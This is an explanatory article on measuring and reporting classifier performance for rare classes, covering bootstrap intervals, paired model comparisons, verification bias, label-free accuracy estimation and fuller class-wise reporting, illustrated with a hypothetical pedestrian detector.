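Medical researchers use the rule of three for side effects that no patient in a trial had. The guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises asking how thorough the methods for detecting side effects were. The equivalent danger for a pedestrian detector is that it misses a person whom the annotators also missed.

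### Intervals for F1 and macro averages

F1 and macro averages aren't simple proportions, so the Wilson formula doesn't apply to them. Their intervals are usually calculated with the bootstrap. A program draws 10,000 images at random from the 10,000 test images, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the score on that sample, and repeats the process several thousand times. The range containing the middle 95% of these scores is the "percentile" interval.

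The road classifier has a pedestrian F1 of 0.69 (interval about 0.60 to 0.76) and a macro F1 of 0.87 (interval about 0.84 to 0.89). More than 90% of the variance in macro F1 comes from the pedestrian class, though pedestrians make up only 1% of the images.

A bootstrap should resample independent units. If the images show 10 people with 10 frames each, it should draw people and keep each person's frames together. A bootstrap can't produce an error that didn't occur in the test. If the classifier found all 10 cyclists, recall is 100% in every resample, and its interval has no width.

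André and colleagues found that the percentile interval was the most reliable across settings, though a variant called BCa was more reliable for F1 on small samples. For accuracy, about 50 cases were typically enough for the percentile interval to contain the true value 94% of the time, but macro recall needed about three times as many. Most of the worst failures involved imbalanced test sets.

A tiny class can greatly widen the interval for macro F1. In *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four language models classify 253 answers that Japanese companies gave to investors. The scale had five steps, from strong refusal to strong commitment, and only two answers were strong refusals. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the interval was 0.56 to 0.68 for accuracy and 0.35 to 0.64 for macro F1.

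The strong-refusal class has only two examples, but its F1 score counts for a fifth of macro F1. In an ordinary bootstrap, about 13% of the resamples would contain neither example, and macro F1 would then depend on how the software handles an absent class.

### Comparing two models on the same cases

Suppose a second road classifier finds 70 of the same 100 pedestrians. Its Wilson interval is 60% to 78%, which overlaps the first classifier's 50% to 69%. We can't tell from this overlap whether the second classifier is better, because both were tested on the same images and probably missed many of the same pedestrians.

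McNemar's test uses only the cases on which exactly one model is right. If the models are equally good, each such case is equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The same two totals can therefore lead to different conclusions:

| | Models agree often | Models agree less |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both find the pedestrian | 55 | 40 |
| Only the first does | 5 | 20 |
| Only the second does | 15 | 30 |
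| Neither does | 25 | 10 |
| Chance of a split at least this uneven if the models are equal | 4% | 20% |
| Approximate 95% interval for the gain in recall | 1 to 19 points | −4 to 24 points |

When a paper gives only the totals, 60 and 70, readers can't tell which column applies. Anyone can run the paired comparison if the team publishes each model's answer for every test case.

Claims of small gains need far more data. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025), Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues examined classification papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading medical imaging conference. The median gain in accuracy over the runner-up was 1 percentage point and the median test set had 500 images, so a typical winner classified about five more images correctly than the runner-up. They estimate that supporting a gain that small takes at least eight times as many images.

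The researchers estimated a more than 5% chance that the runner-up was really as good as the top-ranked model, or better, in 86% of the 43 papers with enough information. The papers didn't report how often their models agreed, so the researchers used typical values from other medical tasks. The conclusion held when they assumed higher or lower agreement.

### Checking many classes at once

Each 95% interval in a table has a 5% chance of missing the true value. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one interval misses is 14% for three intervals and 64% for twenty.

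The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of classes. The chance that at least one interval misses its true value can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it stays at or below 5%. For pedestrian recall, the interval becomes 48% to 71% in a table of three classes and 45% to 73% in a table of twenty.

The number of cases needed per class grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of classes. After correcting for the number of classes, a test with no misses needs 597 cases per class to show a miss rate below 1% if there are 20 classes, and 757 if there are 100.

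*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found the same logarithmic growth in a related problem. It studied classifiers that return a set of plausible labels, which must include the right label at least 90% of the time for every class. The method needs at least 74 labelled examples per class for 95% confidence that all 60 classes in one dataset meet this target, compared with 36 for a single class by the same formula.

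Finding enough examples of rare classes can add more work than the correction does. In a simulation with 345 classes, Han and colleagues needed 91 examples of each. When the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, labelling 345 × 91 cases at random left, on average, 59% of the classes with fewer than 91 examples.

Some claims don't need a correction for testing many classes. Suppose a carmaker will release a classifier only if all 20 of its classes pass the 299-case test. A class with a true miss rate of 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the chance of releasing a classifier with any such class is also at most 5%. But this rule rejects many good classifiers. If every class had a miss rate of 0.1%, all 20 would pass only about once in 400 attempts.

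A team needs to correct for multiple comparisons when it picks out the classes that happened to pass, or the comparisons that happened to favour its model. Chang and colleagues compared four models, which gives six pairs. Two pairs differed significantly in accuracy before correction, and none did after it. They used Holm's method, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 6 = 0.0083, the next smallest with 0.05 / 5, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is too large. The smallest was 0.012, for Claude's lead of 7.5 points over a Qwen model, so the method stopped at the first step.

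### Why the worst class looks worse than it is

Reporting the worst class's score can reveal a failure that the average hides. When class scores are noisy, though, the lowest is usually low partly by chance, just as the best of fifty model variants scores well partly by chance.

Suppose a classifier has a true recall of 80% on each of 20 classes. The lowest observed recall will average about 55% with 10 test cases per class, 72% with 100, and 78% with 1,000. Each class's observed recall is an unbiased estimate, and the bias comes entirely from choosing the lowest after seeing the results. A developer who adds more small classes to the test will tend to see the worst-class score fall, even if the classifier handles every class equally well.

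In the financial study, the two strong refusals largely decided the worst-class score. A model's accuracy on them can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so one mistake caps its worst-class score at 0.5. The standard error was 0.35, larger than the biggest gap between the four models (0.30). Claude came first in the study's main ranking, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came first when the models were ranked by worst-class accuracy alone.

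Chang and colleagues tested 15 combinations of instructions and sampling settings, but every combination used the same two strong refusals, so the repetition added little evidence about how the models handle strong refusals in general. They excluded worst-class accuracy from the main ranking because it was noisy. It would also have been biased downward. With their class sizes, a model that was truly 60% accurate on every class would average roughly 40% on its lowest-scoring class, or roughly 50% if the strong refusals were left out.

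Before ranking the models, they decided that a metric must not depend on any class with fewer than 50 cases. The rule is sensible, but they applied it loosely to macro F1. They counted that metric as based on all 253 cases, although the refusal class has only two cases and gets a fifth of the weight.

A fresh sample of the class that came last gives an unbiased estimate, because the new cases weren't used to single out that class. A large gap still deserves attention despite the bias. The road classifier's interval for pedestrians ends at 69% and the one for vehicles starts at 93%, so bad luck can't plausibly explain why pedestrians came last.

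### How often papers give intervals

Most medical-imaging papers give no confidence interval. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (*Confidence intervals uncovered*, 2024) checked all 221 papers at MICCAI 2023 on segmentation, the task of outlining organs or tumours in an image. Only one gave confidence intervals, and 54.8% gave no measure of variability. The researchers reconstructed the intervals for 77 papers. In 65% of these, the second-best method's average score fell inside the best method's interval.

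Classification papers did somewhat better. Christodoulou and colleagues' 2025 survey added 126 of them, and more than half also reported no uncertainty. Of those that did, 12% gave confidence intervals, which is at most about 6% of all the classification papers. Others gave a standard deviation, but none calculated it on an independent test set. Only 13% tested for statistical significance, though more than 80% printed the best result in bold.

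André and colleagues report that a bootstrap on test sets of this size takes seconds, so computing time is a poor reason to skip it. Small test sets are harder to fix. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy of radiomics, deep learning, and hybrid AI*, a review of 22 studies on classifying lung nodules, found a median test set of about 90 nodules.

Products on the market aren't necessarily better documented. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* looked at 691 devices that the US regulator had cleared by 2023 and found a sample size for only 323 of them. The median sample size among those was 300. If a tenth of 300 patients have a disease, finding all 30 shows only that the device's miss rate is below about 10%.

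## How can field performance be measured when few cases are labelled?

Once a classifier is in use, it makes far more predictions than anyone can check. Operators usually check its alerts, because someone has to respond to them anyway. Checking alerts is enough to measure precision but not recall.

When 1 field image in 1,000 shows a pedestrian, the road classifier gives 211 pedestrian alerts per 100,000 images, and 60 of them are correct. The 40 pedestrians it misses are among the 99,789 images that nobody has checked. Recall calculated from the checked images alone would be 60 out of 60, but the true recall is 60 out of 100.

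Medical statisticians call this error partial verification bias. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) describes it as a missing-data problem, in which true labels are missing mostly for cases with a negative result. Checking some unflagged images doesn't remove the bias if the team pools them with the alerts. A random sample of 1,000 of the 99,789 unflagged images would contain 0.4 missed pedestrians on average, so pooled recall would still be about 99%.

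In medicine, an alert can also change the label, as the sepsis alerts may have done. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) proposes withholding a random share of alerts, which leaves some high-scoring cases that the alert could not have influenced. Withholding alerts is hard to justify for sepsis and unacceptable for emergency braking. A silent trial also keeps alerts from affecting the labels, but it can only measure performance before launch.

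### Checking a random sample of the rest

The pooled figure goes wrong because it counts each unflagged image once, although each one represents many that nobody checked. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, correct this for programs that search health records for patients with a given condition. Reviewers check every patient the program flags and a random sample of the rest. Recall is then estimated as:

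Recall = a / (a + c × N₋ / m)

Here a is the number of correct alerts, N₋ is the number of unflagged cases, m is the number of unflagged cases that reviewers check, and c is the number of misses they find. If reviewers check 1,000 cases, each missed pedestrian they find represents about 100 missed pedestrians among all the unflagged cases.

| Misses found in 1,000 checks | Chance | Estimated misses | Estimated recall |
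|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 67% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 27% | 100 | 38% |
| 2 | 5% | 200 | 23% |

The estimated number of misses is right on average, but no possible sample gives a recall estimate close to the true 60%. For a sample with no misses, Tang and colleagues calculate the largest total number of misses that would still produce such a sample at least 2.5% of the time. Here that number is about 365, so recall could be anywhere from 14% to 100%. To estimate recall to within 10 points, the team would have to check about 36,000 unflagged images.

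Random checks work much better when the class is more common. Tang and colleagues simulated cohorts of 3,000 patients in which 5% to 20% had the condition. In their real example, on breast cancer recurrence, they used samples of 125 to 175 unflagged patients.

### Choosing images by their score

A team can find more misses by checking a larger share of the images that the classifier nearly flagged. Suppose the 2,000 unflagged images with the highest pedestrian scores contain 30 of the 40 misses. The team checks a random 200 of these and a random 800 of the other 97,789. Each miss found in the high-scoring group then counts as 10 misses in the estimate, and each miss found in the low-scoring group counts as about 122. These weights are the inverse of each image's chance of selection. They make the estimated number of misses correct on average, provided that every image had a known chance above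 zero of being selected.

The split of 200 to 800 follows Neyman allocation, a standard rule that makes each group's share of the checks proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its labels. Although three quarters of the misses are in the small group, the low-scoring group gets more checks because it is so large that most of the uncertainty is there. Compared with 1,000 random checks, this design lowers the standard error of the estimated number of misses from 63 to 38. Random checking would need about 2.7 times as many checks to match that. An error of 38 is still large when the true number is 40.

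The design can underestimate misses without any obvious sign when most of them have low scores. If only 5 of the 40 misses were in the high-scoring group, there would be a 75% chance of finding none in the other group. The team would then estimate about 5 misses on average, and a recall of about 92%. A correctly calculated interval would still show how uncertain that estimate is, because finding no misses in 800 checks is compatible with about 370 misses among 97,789 images.

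A classifier that confidently mistakes a pedestrian for empty road gives that image a low pedestrian score, so low-scoring misses are likely. Tang and colleagues therefore start with a random pilot sample and switch to score-based sampling only if the pilot suggests a worthwhile gain. In their simulations, score-based sampling helped when misses were concentrated in certain score groups and made little difference otherwise.

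A different detector may be a better guide, such as a larger model that is too slow to run in the car. Suppose it flags 40 of the 99,789 images, and 30 of them show a pedestrian. By labelling these 40, the team has proved that recall on the full set of images is no higher than 60 / 90, or 67%. The team still needs to check a random sample for pedestrians that both models missed.

Every day, Pinterest samples content by risk score to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that using this score as well as the number of views raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times. A small constant in the sampling formula gives even the lowest-scoring items a chance of selection.

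Favouring high-scoring items too strongly during selection makes the estimate worse. In a simulation, selecting items with probability proportional to their score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Using the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because a few low-scoring items had very large weights. When Dobi and colleagues made the score less informative, the estimate stayed almost unbiased, but its interval widened by up to 63%.

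Pinterest uses a language model to label its samples, at about 95% less cost per label than human reviewers, and people check a random subsample. Labelling errors matter most for rare classes, whether a model or a person makes them. If 0.1% of items break a rule, a labeller that finds 90% of those but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones will measure the rate as 0.19%, nearly double the true figure. An annotator who mistakenly marks a pedestrian in 1 of every 1,000 empty road images would add one false miss to the sample of 1,000, which contains only 0.4 real misses on average. A second person should confirm each miss before the team multiplies it by 100.

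### Combining a few labels with many predictions

Prediction-powered inference uses the classifier's predictions on all the images and a small random sample of labels to correct them:

Estimate = average prediction over all images + average of (label − prediction) over the labelled images

Suppose the team wants to know what share of the 100,000 field images show a vehicle. The classifier calls 9.4% of them "vehicle". In a random sample of 1,000 labelled images, it will on average wrongly call about 8 images "vehicle" and miss about 5 vehicles. Subtracting the 8 and adding the 5 lowers the estimate by 0.3 percentage points, to 9.1%.

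The labels alone would give the same answer on average, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. The combined estimate has a margin of 0.7 points, because the classifier's mistakes about vehicles are much rarer than vehicles. Reaching that margin with labels alone would take about six times as many. The method is valid even if the classifier is inaccurate, as long as the labelled images are a random sample.

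For pedestrians, the correction in prediction-powered inference is noisier than an estimate from the labels alone, because the classifier makes 191 mistakes about them (151 false alerts and 40 misses) while only 100 images show one. Multiplying the predictions by a well-chosen fraction, here about 0.28, prevents this, but the gain is then equivalent to having only about a fifth more labels. The method is most useful for common classes, or with a second model that makes few mistakes on the rare class.

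### Estimating an unknown prevalence

Restating a confusion matrix for the field requires the field prevalence, which the team may not know. If each class looks the same as it did in the test, the numbers of predictions are enough to work it out. Let q be the share of images that the classifier flags, R its recall and F its false-positive rate. Then q = Rπ + F(1 − π), and solving for the prevalence π gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

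π = (q − F) / (R − F)

For the road classifier, this is (0.00211 − 0.00152) / (0.600 − 0.00152), or about 0.001, as it should be.

With more classes there is one equation for each. The pedestrian equation, using the rows of the test matrix, is:

0.00211 = (10/9,000) × π(clear) + (5/900) × π(vehicle) + (60/100) × π(pedestrian)

Solving this equation together with those for the other two classes gives 90.8% clear roads, 9.1% vehicles and 0.1% pedestrians. Unlike the two-class formula, it remains correct when the ratio of vehicles to clear roads changes.

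The estimate for a rare class is sensitive to chance because it is a small difference between two small numbers. The false-positive rate here is based on only 15 false positives in the test set. If chance had produced 10 instead, the two-class formula would give 184 pedestrians per 100,000 images. With 20 it would give 16, and with 22 it would give a negative number.

It also gives a misleading answer when the images change. If extra bollards double the false-positive rate, the classifier raises 363 alerts. The formula attributes the extra alerts to extra pedestrians, so it estimates 353 pedestrians when there are 100, and a precision of 58% when the actual figure is 17%. Checking a few dozen alerts would expose the error.

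### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A classifier's confidence in a prediction is the probability it gives to the predicted class. If those probabilities are right on average, their mean equals accuracy, so accuracy can be estimated without labels. Suppose the road classifier's average confidence is 99.0% on the test images and 97.5% in the field. Three common methods then give three estimates of field accuracy.

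| Method | Calculation | Estimate | Correct if |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Average confidence | Mean confidence in the field | 97.5% | Confidence equals accuracy on average in the field |
| Difference of confidences | Test accuracy minus the fall in confidence, 98.2 − 1.5 | 96.7% | Overconfidence is the same size in the field as in the test |
| Learned threshold | Find the confidence that 98.2% of test images exceed, then count field images above it (here, say, 96.0%) | 96.0% | The share above the threshold still matches the share correct |

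Guillory, Shankar and colleagues introduced the second method, the difference of confidences, in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* after finding that average confidence was too optimistic. They tested models trained on ImageNet on sketches, video frames and other new images. Assuming that accuracy hadn't changed would have been wrong by 23 points on average. The difference of confidences cut the error in predicted accuracy by more than 46% on several of the harder datasets.

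Overall accuracy is of little use for a class as rare as pedestrians. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, therefore adjust the confidences separately for each predicted class and use them to estimate class scores. The idea for recall is to add up probabilities instead of counting labels:

Estimated recall = sum of pedestrian probabilities over the alerts / sum of pedestrian probabilities over all images

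If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, they sum to 60 over the alerts and to 40 over the 99,789 other images, an average of 0.0004 per other image. If the classifier's average for those images is 0.0001 instead, estimated recall is 86%, and if it is 0.001, estimated recall is 38%. Few classifiers estimate probabilities so close to zero accurately enough to avoid errors of this size.

Li and colleagues also divide the leftover probability equally among the classes that the classifier didn't choose. An image classified as "clear road" with 99% confidence would count as half a percent of a pedestrian, and 90,394 such images would add up to 452 pedestrians. Fitting the adjustments to labelled data can offset some of this, but an equal split suits such a rare class poorly.

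They tested several confidence-based methods on two sets of small photographs and one of skin lesions, under 197 kinds of shift. These are the average errors, in percentage points:

| Estimated score | Same adjustment for every class | Separate adjustment for each class |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| F1 | 21.3 | 14.0 |
| Recall | 20.4 | 15.0 |
| Precision | 31.2 | 27.0 |

Separate adjustments clearly help. But with an error of 15 points, a true recall of 60% could be estimated as 45% or 75%, which is too rough for deciding whether a pedestrian detector is safe. Combining several measures of confidence gave better estimates.

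### A yes-or-no test

Deciding whether accuracy has fallen by more than a set margin is easier than estimating accuracy exactly. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) do this in *Suitability Filter*, using labelled data from the original source and unlabelled data from the field. They train a small model to predict whether the classifier is right on each image from 12 features of the classifier's output, such as its confidence and the gap between its two highest scores. They then average these predictions over the test images and over the field images, and compare the two averages with a statistical test. The result is "suitable" if the test rules out a fall larger than the margin, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

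Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite photographs. The field photographs came from the same source as the test set in about a third of the experiments, and from later years in the rest. In the roughly 8,400 experiments where accuracy was more than 3 points below the test score, the filter never classed the classifier as suitable. It made some mistakes when accuracy had fallen by less than 3 points.

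The filter's guarantee depends on how accurate the small model is in the field, which can't be measured without labels. Pouget and colleagues suggest labelling a small field sample from time to time and adjusting the margin to match. If the small model overstates accuracy by 2 points in the field and by 0.5 points on the test set, the margin should be 1.5 points stricter. They also say the filter isn't meant for label shift or for applications where the worst cases matter more than the average.

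### Where confidence fails

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on when these methods work. In *ODP-Bench*, they tested ten of them on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they measured the rank correlation between the models' predicted and true performance, and counted a method as effective if the correlation was above 0.7.

| Dataset | What changes | Effective methods, of 10 | Correlation for the learned threshold |
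|---|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial noise, blur and similar | 9 | 0.95 |
| NICO++ | Backgrounds | 9 | 0.97 |
| iWildCam | Locations of wildlife cameras | 0 | 0.67 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 2 | 0.30 |
| CelebA | Only blond men | 0 | 0.39 |
| CheXpert | Only women who are ill | 1 | 0.05 |

The methods did well on artificial corruptions, which most earlier studies had used to test them, and badly on CelebA and CheXpert, where a shortcut learned in training fails. Most of the blond people in CelebA's training photographs are women, so models learn to associate blond hair with women and confidently label blond men as not blond. On CheXpert, the difference of confidences had a correlation of −0.75 with the models' actual performance, so it tended to rate worse models higher.

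Small or unusual groups alone did not cause the failure. When Yu and colleagues applied five of the methods to one category at a time in a dataset without such a strong shortcut, the average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79. The road classifier is at risk if it relies on a shortcut like the second camera's colours. In images without those colours, the classifier could miss most pedestrians and still be confident that the road was clear.

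These results also make the Suitability Filter's findings look less general. Pouget and colleagues used three datasets, and in ODP-Bench the learned threshold had correlations of 0.96, 0.98 and 0.81 on them. Confidence is therefore a good guide to accuracy on all three.

A method can also fail because it is built for the wrong kind of change. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) estimated the F1 of a model that predicts which customers of a music service will leave. In one scenario customers actually became less active, and in another a database fault recorded zero activity for half of them.

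| Average error in estimated F1 | Customers less active | Database fault | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Assume F1 hasn't changed | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Reweight old labelled customers to match the new ones | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Match each new customer to an old one and copy the label | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.36 |

Reweighting is correct if customers with the same recorded activity are as likely to leave as before, and copying labels is correct if only the recording has changed. Each method was accurate in its own scenario but worse than doing nothing in the other. When both changes happened at once, doing nothing was best. A team therefore has to know why its data changed before choosing a method.

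### Predicting losses with generated images

Before replacing a camera or scanner, a team can alter its labelled test images to look as if they came from the new device, and run the classifier on them. Teams usually make simple changes to brightness, contrast or blur. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a generative model on medical images and the type of scanner that took each one. The model encodes an X-ray, swaps the scanner type and decodes the result. The new image should look like an X-ray of the same patient taken on the other scanner.

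For classifiers that detect pneumonia, the changes in performance predicted from the generated images had a correlation of 0.93 with the real changes. The correlation was 0.30 for sharpening, the best of the simple alterations. Predictions from the generated images also got the direction of every change right, including an improvement on one of the two scanners.

The correlation of 0.93 probably overstates how well the method works. It pools 18 results, half from a move that lowered performance and half from the reverse move, which raised it, so predicting the direction of each change correctly is enough to produce a high correlation. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement in the order of the results, was only 0.49.

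On mammograms, the generated images predicted the right direction 96% of the time but underestimated the size of the losses. For one older scanner, the average error in AUC was 0.031, only slightly lower than the 0.033 for the best simple alteration. A team could use such a test to decide which classifier to try first on a new scanner, but not to state how well that classifier will perform there.

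The generative model also needs images from the new scanner, but those images don't need diagnoses. A carmaker could collect comparable unlabelled images by driving with the new camera for a few weeks. It would then have to check that the generator doesn't blur away small, distant pedestrians, or the test would measure the generator's mistakes as well as the camera's effect.

### When the labels change but the images don't

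Label-free methods cannot detect a change in the correct labels if the inputs stay the same, because they calculate their estimates from the images and the classifier's outputs. Counting e-scooter riders as pedestrians cut recall from 60% to 41% without changing any image or output. Any label-free estimate of recall would have stayed the same, so it could not have been right both before and after the change.

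Labels can reveal a drop in accuracy, but detection is slow when few cases are labelled. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated such a drop in a program that sorts requests to a virtual assistant, by turning a share of its confident correct answers into errors. The paper's monitor labels 5% of traffic and corrects for testing 40 times. When 2.5% of the confident correct answers were turned into errors, the monitor detected only 11.3% of the drops within 2,000 probes.

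Whether that is a poor result depends on how many of the 2,000 probes had labels, which Priye and colleagues don't state. If all of them did, a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7.5% would mean about 150 errors instead of 100, with random variation of about 10, and a reasonable monitor should usually detect it. If only 5% did, the same rise would add just two or three errors among 100 labelled probes, and a monitor would have very little chance of detecting it.

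Even 2,000 labelled images would be too few for pedestrians if the team chose them at random, because only about two would show a pedestrian. A change of definition takes much less work to detect, because annotators can relabel the old test images under the current rules.

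## How should class-wise results be reported?

A supplier's data sheet for the road classifier might contain only one line about its performance:

> 98.2% accuracy and a weighted F1 of 0.98 on 10,000 held-out images.

Both numbers are correct, but a buyer couldn't tell from them that the classifier missed 40 of 100 pedestrians. The full scikit-learn printout would show the 60% recall, but not how many people appear in those 100 images or how many false alerts to expect on a real road.

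### A fuller report on the same test

A fuller report needs some facts about the test images. Suppose they are pairs of frames from 5,000 separate scenes, and the 50 pedestrian scenes show 50 different people. The report could then begin with a sentence for readers who will skip the tables:

> The classifier missed about four in ten pedestrians in images filmed in one city, mostly by day. This test does not show how many it would miss in other cities, in bad weather or with another camera.

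The main table combines the confusion matrix with each class's scores and their 95% intervals.

| True class | Called clear | Called vehicle | Called pedestrian | Images (scenes) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clear road | 8,910 | 80 | 10 | 9,000 (4,500) | 99.0% (98.7–99.2) | 99.2% (98.9–99.4) |
| Vehicle | 45 | 850 | 5 | 900 (450) | 94.4% (92.3–96.0) | 90.4% (87.9–92.5) |
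| Pedestrian | 30 | 10 | 60 | 100 (50) | 60% (48–71) | 80% (67–89) |

These intervals assume a correlation of 0.5 between the two frames of a scene, so each image counts as two thirds of an independent case. The report should state that assumption, because a reader may have reason to think the frames are more alike.

The next table breaks pedestrian recall down by slice, meaning a group of cases that share a condition.

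| Pedestrian images | Found | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Day | 52 of 80 | 65% (52–76) |
| Night | 8 of 20 | 40% (19–66) |
| At least 50 pixels tall | 48 of 60 | 80% (65–90) |
| Under 50 pixels tall | 12 of 40 | 30% (16–49) |
| Rain, snow or fog | No images | Not tested |

The last row matters as much as the others, because without it a reader might assume that the overall figure covers bad weather.

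The remaining facts fit in a short list:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Operating point | The class with the highest score wins. The team fixed this rule in advance and scored the test set once. |
| Expected prevalence | 1 pedestrian image in 1,000, a rough estimate from customers' cars |
| Pedestrian precision at that prevalence | 28% (about 17–43), or 60 correct and 151 false alerts per 100,000 images |
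| Excluded | 40 images of barely visible pedestrians. The classifier found 10 of them, so recall would be 50% with these included. |
| Refused | None; the classifier answers on every image |
| Collection | One city, March to June 2025, two cars with the same camera |
| Labels | Two annotators per image, working without the classifier's answers; a third settled disagreements |

The team could also publish a file with one row per image, giving the scene, true class, scores and conditions. Anyone could then recompute the results for a different threshold or subset of the images.

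### Choosing a headline number from the costs of errors

In medical imaging, accuracy is still the usual main metric. Christodoulou and colleagues found it in 72% of the classification papers in their 2025 survey. But accuracy gives every error the same weight.

When some confusions are worse than others, Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics Reloaded*, generally recommend expected cost:

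Expected cost = Σ over classes i and j of πᵢ × rᵢⱼ × cᵢⱼ

Here πᵢ is the share of cases in class i, rᵢⱼ is the share of class i that the model labels j, and cᵢⱼ is the cost of that error. If every error has a cost of 1, the expected cost is the error rate.

Suppose a carmaker takes one needless braking as its unit and settles on these costs:

| True class | Called clear | Called vehicle | Called pedestrian |
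|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clear road | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Vehicle | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Pedestrian | 1,000 | 10 | 0 |

A pedestrian called "vehicle" costs much less than one called "clear road", because the car would probably brake anyway.

The carmaker is comparing the original classifier with a more cautious one on the same images. The cautious model labels 80 of the 100 pedestrians correctly. It labels 12 of the other 20 "clear road" and 8 "vehicle". It labels 150 of the 9,000 clear roads "vehicle" and another 150 "pedestrian". It labels 45 of the 900 vehicles "clear road" and another 15 "pedestrian".

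| Score | Original | Cautious |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy at field prevalence | 98.5% | 96.3% |
| Macro F1 on the test set | 0.867 | 0.776 |
| Macro recall | 0.845 | 0.900 |
| Expected cost per 1,000 field images | 765 | 607 |

The original model has higher accuracy and macro F1, but the cautious one has the lower expected cost. The calculation also shows something none of the averages would: about 59% of the original model's cost comes from vehicles it classifies as "clear road". The developers may therefore gain more by fixing those errors than by finding more pedestrians.

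People won't agree on how bad it is to miss a pedestrian, but they may not need to. With the weights for other errors fixed, the cautious model is better whenever calling a pedestrian "clear road" is more than about 122 times as bad as one needless braking. Most people would presumably put the ratio far above that, so the choice is easy. Publishing this break-even ratio lets readers apply their own judgement.

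The class shares in the formula should come from the field. With the test set's shares, where pedestrians are ten times as common as in the field, the break-even ratio would be only 11, and the cautious model would seem the better choice to people who shouldn't use it. *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein, 2025) lists expected cost among the metrics that don't depend on prevalence. That is true only if whoever calculates it fixes the class shares instead of copying them from whatever test set is at hand.

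Maier-Hein and colleagues also include net benefit, which puts the benefit and harm of acting on a model's output on one scale and so can show whether the model is worth using at all. At field prevalence, the original model raises 151 false pedestrian alerts for 60 correct ones. Its alerts are better than no alerts if the benefit of finding one pedestrian is more than about 2.5 times the harm of one false alert.

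Expected cost can still hide poor performance on one class, as can any single score that covers several classes. Maier-Hein and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting scores for each class.

### How selective reporting misleads

A team can mislead readers without altering a single prediction, simply by choosing what to print.

The easiest way to make a classifier look good is to pick a flattering average. The original model's seller could quote macro F1 and the cautious model's seller could quote macro recall, and each would appear to have the better product. To prevent this, the buyer or the organiser of a comparison should choose the metric before anyone sees the results, and give a reason for it. This is uncommon even in formal contests. Reinke and colleagues report that more than half of the biomedical image analysis competitions held between 2018 and 2022 gave no justification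 for their metrics, and a quarter justified them by saying they were common. Three competitions based their final rankings on two metrics that were identical except in name.

A team can also merge a weak class into a stronger one. If the road report combined vehicles and pedestrians into a class called "obstacle", the classifier would have found 925 of 1,000 obstacles, for a recall of 92.5%. Macro F1 would rise from 0.867 to 0.954, although no prediction had changed. Merging is reasonable if the car responds to both classes the same way, but the team should still report that the classifier recognised only 70 of the 100 pedestrians as obstacles of any kind.

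Dropping ambiguous cases can also raise recall. If the team removed pedestrians under 50 pixels tall because they were too small to label reliably, recall would rise from 60% to 80%. This might be defensible, since small pedestrians are usually far away and the car may have another chance to detect them. But the headline result would then have to be "80% recall for pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall".

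A rebalanced test set can hide false alerts. With equal numbers of clear roads, vehicles and pedestrians, the cautious model would be 90% accurate, and 96% of its pedestrian alerts would be correct. At field prevalence, fewer than 5% of its pedestrian alerts would be correct, with about 21 false alerts for each correct one. The cautious model may still be the right choice at the costs above, but the buyer should know about the false alerts before installing it in a car that brakes by itself.

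A team that has spent months on a model will often find good reasons to report the version of the results that looks best, even with no intention to deceive. Christodoulou and colleagues list a similar habit, testing many models on the same data and reporting only the best, among the main causes of false claims. They estimated that in 58% of the classification papers they could assess, there was more than a 30% chance that the top-ranked model was no better than the runner-up.

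### What existing guidance covers

The most detailed guidance comes from medicine. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items for reporting studies of models that predict a patient's present or future condition. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers diagnostic tests that use AI. The comparison below uses the item wording in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*.

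| Part of the road report | TRIPOD+AI | STARD-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion matrix | No item | Yes |
| Confidence intervals | Yes | Yes |
| How the team chose the threshold | Only when developing a model | Yes, and whether in advance |
| Results by slice | Yes, for key subgroups | If the team analysed them |
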